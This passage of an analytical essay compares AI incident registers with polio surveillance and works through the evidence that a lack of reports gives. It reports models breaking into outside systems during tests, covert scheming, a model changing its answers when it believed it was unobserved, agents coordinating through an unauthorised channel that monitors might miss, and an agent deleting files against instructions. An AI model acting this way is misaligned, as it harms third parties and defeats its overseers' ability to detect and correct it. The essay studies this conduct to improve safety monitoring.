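Searching stored transcripts requires the developer's cooperation, but outsiders can search conversations that users have made public. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected conversations with AI systems that people had posted on the social network X, as screenshots or links to the original chat.

The researchers were looking for *scheming*, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of its developers or users. They also included related behaviour that was not covert, such as an agent ignoring an instruction and deleting files. Software screened the posts and gave the evidence in each a score out of nine. Cases that scored at least five counted as incidents, and the researchers merged multiple reports of the same event.

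Researchers identified 698 incidents in more than 183,420 transcripts posted between October 2025 and March 2026, or about one per 260 transcripts. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last, while the number of posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold, so growing discussion does not seem to explain the whole increase. Incidents rose roughly threefold relative to those posts, but this does not measure the change in the rate of harm, because the number of posts reflects attention rather than how much people used AI agents, which may also have grown considerably.

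Unlike a press-based incident register, the method can pick up technical failures that no journalist would cover, and it could do so within minutes instead of weeks or months. For harms that users can see, it might considerably raise the chance of detection. Suppose a register has a monthly sensitivity of 5% for some harm class and social media monitoring has a monthly sensitivity of 20%. If the two are independent, their combined sensitivity is 24%, and six months without a report in either would raise a prior of 50% to 84%, compared with 58% for the register alone.

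The register and the monitoring are probably not independent, because journalists also read X. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention an incident with Replit's coding agent that appeared on X before it attracted wide attention. If these harms reach the register only through posts that the monitoring would find anyway, the register adds nothing, and the combined result is 79% instead of 84%.

False reports are another difficulty, and the silence calculation leaves them out. Screenshots are easier to fake than links to the original chat, and the scoring software can misread either. A search of hundreds of thousands of posts might therefore produce a few apparent incidents of a harm that has never occurred. Someone would have to investigate each one, as vets investigate positive tests.

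Social media monitoring would have revealed almost nothing about the break-ins. The January incident happened during the study period, but the transcript was in Anthropic's storage, where no user could see or post it. Members of the public can post only about the systems they use, so a lack of posts is not evidence about models in internal tests.

The researchers also detected zero cases of catastrophic scheming. Somebody would probably have noticed a catastrophe that had already caused visible damage. But users post about an incident only if they realise that something is wrong, and scheming is covert by definition, so the method is least likely to find the cases in which the concealment worked.

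## Where AI incidents differ from paralysis cases

An AI system may conceal its actions, and the better it does so, the harder it is to detect. Poliovirus cannot do this, which is one of several reasons polio is easier to monitor. Most differences between the two make a period without AI incident reports weaker evidence of absence than an equally long period without reported polio cases, although AI developers also have some advantages.

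### The share of cases that becomes visible

Type 1 poliovirus paralyses about 1 in 200 of the susceptible people it infects. This share falls as immunity spreads, but it does not jump suddenly, as the equivalent share for AI incidents could when a new model is released. Nightingale and colleagues could therefore use one value for all of Nigeria from 2014 to 2020, while updating the figures for notification and stool sampling by district and month.

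No comparable share is known for any class of AI harm. The closest estimate is for chatbots and self-harm. The 2024 estimates given earlier imply one AI Incident Database entry per 1.2 million harmful conversations. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found 12 entries and estimated 4 million such conversations, or one entry per 330,000. The visible share therefore rose 3.6-fold. But only six of the 2025 entries described individual people. The rest were safety tests or reports covering many cases at once, and without them the visible share less than doubled.

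The chatbots also changed. Under the study's assumptions, ChatGPT's default model responded badly in about 60% of the relevant conversations until July 2025, but in about 8% by the last three months of the year. If the remaining failures are milder or more severe than the earlier ones, they will reach journalists at a different rate.

An outdated detection probability is most dangerous when a new model's incidents are harder to see. The illustrative company's models, if the harm is present, break into two outside systems a month, with a detection probability p of 8%. Suppose the company switches after a year to a model whose break-ins are only a quarter as likely to be reported. Starting from a 50% probability of freedom, an analyst who keeps using 8% will calculate 97.9% after 24 months without a report. The correct figure is 91.7%. If the new model's incidents were easier to see, the analyst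 would underestimate the probability of freedom.

Insurers have a similar problem with past claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so loss models fitted to old claims lag behind. A developer can remeasure p for each new AI model by planting test cases made with that model. Until it does, an analyst should use the low end of the plausible range for p.

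### Deciding what counts as a case

Paralysis alone does not establish that a child has polio, so a laboratory has to find the virus. *The role of genetic sequencing and analysis in the polio eradication programme* (Jorgensen, Pons-Salort and colleagues, 2020) describes how technicians try to grow the virus in two kinds of cell, one engineered to carry the human receptor for poliovirus. Genetic tests then identify the type and distinguish wild virus from vaccine virus. The process takes two to three weeks. Nightingale and colleagues assume there are no false positives, because every positive result is followed up.

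Even careful readers of the same AI incident report can disagree about what happened. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, classified 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children. Two researchers worked independently, and the team measured their agreement on 150 of the cases with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Alpha was 0.73 for the kind of harm and 0.67 for the kind of failure that led to it, both below the usual threshold of 0.80 for firm conclusions. For 112 of the 1,331 incidents, the reports contained too little information to classify the harm to the child.

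Judgements about cause can also change. In July 2026, Anthropic described its first three break-ins as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as intended. By September, after a longer investigation, it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and it described both as forms of misalignment. A register of misalignment incidents might therefore have listed none of these events in July and all three in September, while a register of break-ins would have listed all three in both months.

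When the definition of an incident is disputed, editors may reject real incidents or accept false ones. If they reject real ones, p is lower than it seems, and an empty register is weaker evidence of absence. Accepting even one false incident can lead to the wrong conclusion that the harm is present, because the formula used so far treats a single report as proof.

Suppose that the register in the illustrative case also receives about one false report every four years, and nobody can tell false reports from real ones. If it has received exactly one report after 24 months, the probability that the harm is absent rises from a prior of 50% to 84%, because the register would probably have received about four reports if the harm were present. The analyst should therefore neither ignore the report nor treat it as proof that the harm is present.

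The best fix is to define the harm class by events that records can confirm. For example, "a model under test gained access to a computer outside the approved list" is easier to check than "a misaligned model attacked a company". The people who keep incident registers can then record the suspected cause separately and revise it without changing the count.

### Paralysis from other causes

Polio surveillance can be checked against the rate of paralysis from other causes, and almost no AI register has a comparable check. *Enterovirus circulation in the WHO European region, 2015–2022* lists 46 types of enterovirus other than polio in samples from people with acute flaccid paralysis (AFP) and their contacts, and enteroviruses are only one group of causes. Greece has been free of polio since 2002, but *Surveillance of Acute Flaccid Paralysis (AFP) in Greece* explains that the yearly number of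 AFP reports still indicates whether a country could detect the disease.

Where the risk of polio is high, the programme asks for at least two non-polio AFP reports a year per 100,000 children under 15, twice the usual minimum. At that rate, a district with 150,000 children should report about three a year. If its health workers were looking properly, it would have only about a 5% chance of reporting none, so a year without any is a strong sign that surveillance has stopped.

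A fall in testing can reveal a temporary weakness in surveillance. According to *Ethiopia towards polio eradication*, the COVID-19 pandemic cut AFP testing in 2020 by 34% worldwide and 46% in Africa. An analyst can lower the monthly sensitivity s for the affected months, much as Nightingale and colleagues adjust each district's chance of notification.

The target of two is a minimum, and actual rates vary widely. *Progress toward poliomyelitis eradication* (Whitmire, Wadood et al., 2026) gives rates for 28 high-risk countries in 2024, ranging from 1.1 per 100,000 in Papua New Guinea to 31.2 in Afghanistan. Pakistan had 22,235 AFP reports and 74 cases of wild polio, or about 300 reports for every case. A rate fifteen times the target does not make surveillance fifteen times as sensitive, and Nigeria's rates were high even while polio was spreading undetected in Borno.

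AI registers usually publish only the cases they accept. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes software that screens about 1,000 AI-related news events a day and keeps around 10 as incidents or hazards, though the same page elsewhere gives an average of 30. Publishing the rejected events would show that the software was running, but many are probably ordinary news about AI. A paralysed child without polio is more informative because the case looks like polio and passes through the same clinics and laboratories as a polio case would. The closest AI equivalent would be a suspected incident that a reviewer investigated and cleared.

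SecurityBrief New Zealand reports, for example, that OpenAI's internal monitoring system raised no alerts of the highest severity in five months but about 1,000 moderate ones, many of them from deliberate tests. A count of lesser alerts makes a report of zero serious ones easier to believe. In August 2026, METR (2026) announced that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update. If the update includes how many suspicious runs the reviewers examined and cleared, readers will be able to judge how thoroughly they looked.

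Companies could also use these counts to adjust p. Suppose reviewers in the illustrative case normally investigate and clear 40 suspected break-ins a month, and the number falls to 10 although the company runs as many tests as before. If real break-ins go through the same process, p has probably fallen from 8% to about 2%, and s from 14.8% to 3.9%. An outside analyst who didn't have the count would keep using the old values and become too confident. However, a normal count shows only that reviewers are working, not that they would recognise an unfamiliar kind of break-in.

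### One chain or many separate events

Wild poliovirus survives only through an unbroken chain of infections, so the longer certifiers wait, the more likely it is to have died out. In the earlier calculation that began with 15 infected people, the virus had a 68% chance of dying out within three years even if nobody was looking for it.

Most AI harms do not die out in this way. Polio's three-year rule depends partly on this process, so an analyst who applied the rule to an AI harm would overestimate the probability of freedom.

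Polio itself has exceptions. The oral vaccine contains weakened live virus, which can regain the ability to spread and cause paralysis, so new chains of transmission can start wherever people use the vaccine and immunity is low. Whitmire and colleagues report that 14 countries detected circulating vaccine-derived virus in 2024 after detecting none in 2023. The virus can also persist without spreading, in people whose immune systems cannot clear it. Jorgensen and colleagues describe a person in the United Kingdom who was still shedding vaccine-derived virus about 28 years after vaccination.

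AI incidents can share a common cause rather than spread from one to the next. Trout and colleagues report that over 80% of deployments depend on models from just three providers, so one defect could cause similar failures at many companies. Anthropic's four break-ins all involved the same fault in a partner's test environments. Such a fault can cause many incidents, but repairing it can end them all at once.

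A repair can therefore shorten the wait without reports, which takes years for polio. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that a single fault caused every break-in at the illustrative company, and engineers have removed it. The analyst can start with a prior of 80% on the day of the repair. Reaching 95% then takes about 10 months without a report, compared with 18 months from a prior of 50%.

The prior should rarely be close to 100%, because other causes may remain. Anthropic points out that in the incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Repairing the partner's test environments would not have prevented that incident.

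### How long the harm went unnoticed

Genetic sequencing can show how long a poliovirus circulated before anyone found it. Laboratories read VP1, a stretch of 906 genetic letters that changes by about 1%, or nine letters, a year. *The Role of Research in Viral Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs* equates each 1% difference between two viruses with about one year of undetected circulation. The method is imprecise over short periods. If changes occur at random, a nine-letter difference could reflect anything from about five months to nearly two years.

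An *orphan virus* differs by at least 1.5% from every virus previously detected, which means surveillance missed its recent ancestors. *The role of supplementary environmental surveillance to complement acute flaccid paralysis surveillance* uses the share of orphans to measure how good surveillance is. In Pakistan, 7.7% of the viruses from AFP cases between 2011 and 2013 were orphans, according to Jorgensen and colleagues. Including sewage samples reduced the share to 4.9%, because about a third of the orphans had close relatives in the sewage.

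Each orphan is evidence of many missed infections. If infections in a chain are a month apart, 18 months of hidden circulation means that at least 18 people in succession caught the virus undetected. Sequencing also showed that the virus in Borno had been spreading unseen for years, but only after health workers had found paralysed children, whose virus could then be sequenced.

An AI incident contains no such record of earlier cases. When a register receives its first report of a harm class, an analyst cannot tell from the report alone whether the harm is new. If the analyst assumes it is, the earlier lack of reports will seem to reflect a true absence of incidents, and the analyst may continue to overestimate s.

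Stored logs can partly solve this problem, and they give exact dates. In August, Anthropic discovered an incident that had happened that January. If registers recorded when each incident happened and when it was discovered, they could publish the share discovered more than six months late, a rough equivalent of the share of orphan viruses. But unlike an orphan virus, which proves that other infections came before it, a log entry proves only that one incident happened, so finding any others requires a search.

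### Who makes the report

Doctors can report a paralysed child without admitting any fault. Polio programmes also do not rely on doctors alone. *Understanding barriers to stool adequacy* describes how surveillance staff in Pakistan visit selected health facilities, search the patient registers for possible AFP cases and sign the registers they have reviewed. Any health worker or community informant can also report a case.

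Vaccine-derived polio is a partial exception, because the eradication programme promotes the vaccine that causes it. In 2024 the programme recorded 464 cases of paralysis from circulating vaccine-derived viruses and 99 from wild virus. Vaccine-derived cases would be hard to pass off as something else, since laboratories compare each virus with the original vaccine strain. A type 2 virus counts as vaccine-derived if it differs from that strain by at least six nucleotides in the VP1 region. An organisation can therefore reliably report harm from its own product if routine tests establish the cause.

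An AI developer often has to report an incident that its own model caused, using records that only it can see. Outside reviewers can check its account, but the developer may have control over what they publish. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic had the right to block their review or remove any part of it. They say that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

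A company's right to block a review is less of a problem for readers than a right to edit it. Suppose a reviewer has an 80% chance of finding a past break-in if there was one. If the company can only block the whole review, a published review that reports no break-in is still good evidence, because the company would have had to block a review that reported one. It raises the probability of no break-in from 50% to 83%. If the company can delete single findings, it could publish a clean review either way, so the probability stays at 50%. A statement that the company removed nothing restores the 83%, as long as the reviewers would refuse to sign a false one.

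Even an unedited review is limited by what the reviewers can examine. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they would have had little chance of finding an incident the company had left out. Later arrangements are broader, closer to searching a clinic's registers than to reading its annual report. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that METR's researchers gained access to internal systems in October. For its investigation of the four break-ins, METR can also read transcripts from outside the periods when they happened, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

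### Hiding from observers

People who misuse AI can change their behaviour to avoid detection, whereas poliovirus spreads the same way whether or not a laboratory tests the sewage. As Mengesha and colleagues put it, "attackers declare nothing", and failed attacks go unreported. When the researchers applied their method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they could not classify the trend in either.

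Concealment can cancel the benefit of better monitoring. Suppose a company doubles its chance of detecting each case of misuse on its platform from 20% to 40%, and half of the people responsible move to private copies of a model that nobody monitors. The company will detect 40% of the remaining half, which is 20% of the total, the same as before. Misuse on its own platform will have halved, so the company may conclude that the harm has become rarer.

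Models may also act or answer differently depending on whether they appear to be observed. When Anthropic questioned Claude Mythos 5 about its break-in, the model was more likely to admit possible harm if told that outside observers would not see its answers. Its answers were inconsistent, and Anthropic now thinks it should not have made strong claims about its models' beliefs based on what they said.

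There is little direct evidence on concealment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated the Hugging Face intrusion on an unauthorised shared message board. Monitors may miss activity on such a channel, whether or not the agents intended to hide it. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in its own incidents. Neither case shows how often models conceal what they do.

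Good behaviour in a test may also fail to carry over to real use. When Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, two newer models took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems. The same caution applies to tests in which a model does no harm.

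If models or users hide some incidents, the detection probability measured with ordinary test cases will be too high. Developers can reduce the error by keeping network records that the model cannot edit and by collecting reports from victims. They can also compare a model's behaviour with and without signs that someone is watching. If the difference is large, results from watched runs should count for less.

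### Advantages over polio surveillance

AI developers can keep transcripts for years and examine them again whenever their methods improve. By contrast, poliovirus in sewage loses 90% of its ability to infect cells in 26 days at 23°C, according to Jorgensen and colleagues. This makes it harder to grow in a laboratory, though direct genetic tests may still find it.

Developers can also count their exposure exactly. Nightingale and colleagues estimated how many children Nigeria's surveillance covered by using projections from a 2006 census and assuming that each sewage site served the people living within 5 km. Anthropic, by contrast, could give the exact number of runs it had reviewed. The planted test cases described earlier are a third advantage.

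These advantages matter most when the harm is rare. Suppose break-ins would occur only once a year on average. With p at 8%, two years without a report would raise the probability of freedom from a prior of 50% to 54%. Suppose the company then searches all its transcripts from those two years with a better method, and tests with planted cases show that it recognises 90% of break-ins that leave a usable record. If 80% of break-ins leave one, p for those years rises to 72%, and finding nothing would raise the probability of freedom to 81%. The original monitoring would need 18 years without a report to reach the same figure.

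The calculation assumes that the company kept the transcripts and that no single fault hides every break-in. Searching private conversations would raise privacy problems that do not arise for the company's own tests. Only the company has the records and the exact count of runs, so outsiders benefit only if it shares them or lets someone else examine them.

### Three harm classes compared

The differences affect some kinds of AI harm far more than others.

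| | Fatal self-driving crashes | Break-ins by models under test | Slow psychological harm from chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | High | Unknown, and may change with each model | Very low |
| Confirming a case | Physical evidence, though the cause may be disputed | Network records, if they exist | Requires judging cause over weeks or months |
| Background cases | Minor collisions | Cleared alerts, rarely published | No agreed equivalent |
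| Dating the harm | Usually immediate | Exact, from logs | Often no clear beginning |
| Who can report | Company, police or witnesses | Mainly the developer, sometimes a victim | Users, families or courts |
| Exposure | Miles driven | Number of runs | Conversations, counted only by the operator |

Polio methods work best for self-driving cars. Mengesha and colleagues cite vehicle crash filings as an example of direct measurement, the strongest kind of evidence. Collisions in general are too frequent for a lack of reports to be an issue, since companies testing in California reported at least one a month. But for a rarer harm, such as fatal crashes, reports of minor collisions can show that reporting works, as reports of non-polio paralysis do for polio. If a company keeps reporting minor collisions, a lack of fatal crash reports is unlikely to be due to a failure of reporting. The analyst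 still needs enough miles to rule out the chosen rate, and each major software update may introduce the harm again.

Waiting for reports is a poor way to find break-ins by models under test, as Anthropic's four missed cases showed, but searching for them can work well. This class of harm benefits most from stored logs, exact exposure data and planted cases. A developer that uses all three, and lets outsiders check the results, could eventually have better evidence than many polio programmes. Without them, a developer's lack of reports is only weak evidence that no break-ins occurred.

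Slow psychological harm is the type of AI incident least like a paralysis case. Jiao and colleagues describe a 14-year-old who died by suicide after a months-long relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. They point out that in such a case, no single message has to cross a safety threshold. A reviewer could therefore read every message individually and find nothing. Even a reviewer who reads the whole history would have difficulty establishing how much the chatbot contributed, because people also come to harm for many other reasons.

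So few of these cases reach a register that an empty one is almost worthless as evidence. Mengesha and colleagues recommend using prevalence surveys and data from the platforms instead. OpenAI published some of this data in October 2025, reporting that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Researchers could follow such users over time, with their consent, and compare them with similar people who do not use chatbots. This would measure how much harm chatbots add, which counting individual incidents cannot do.
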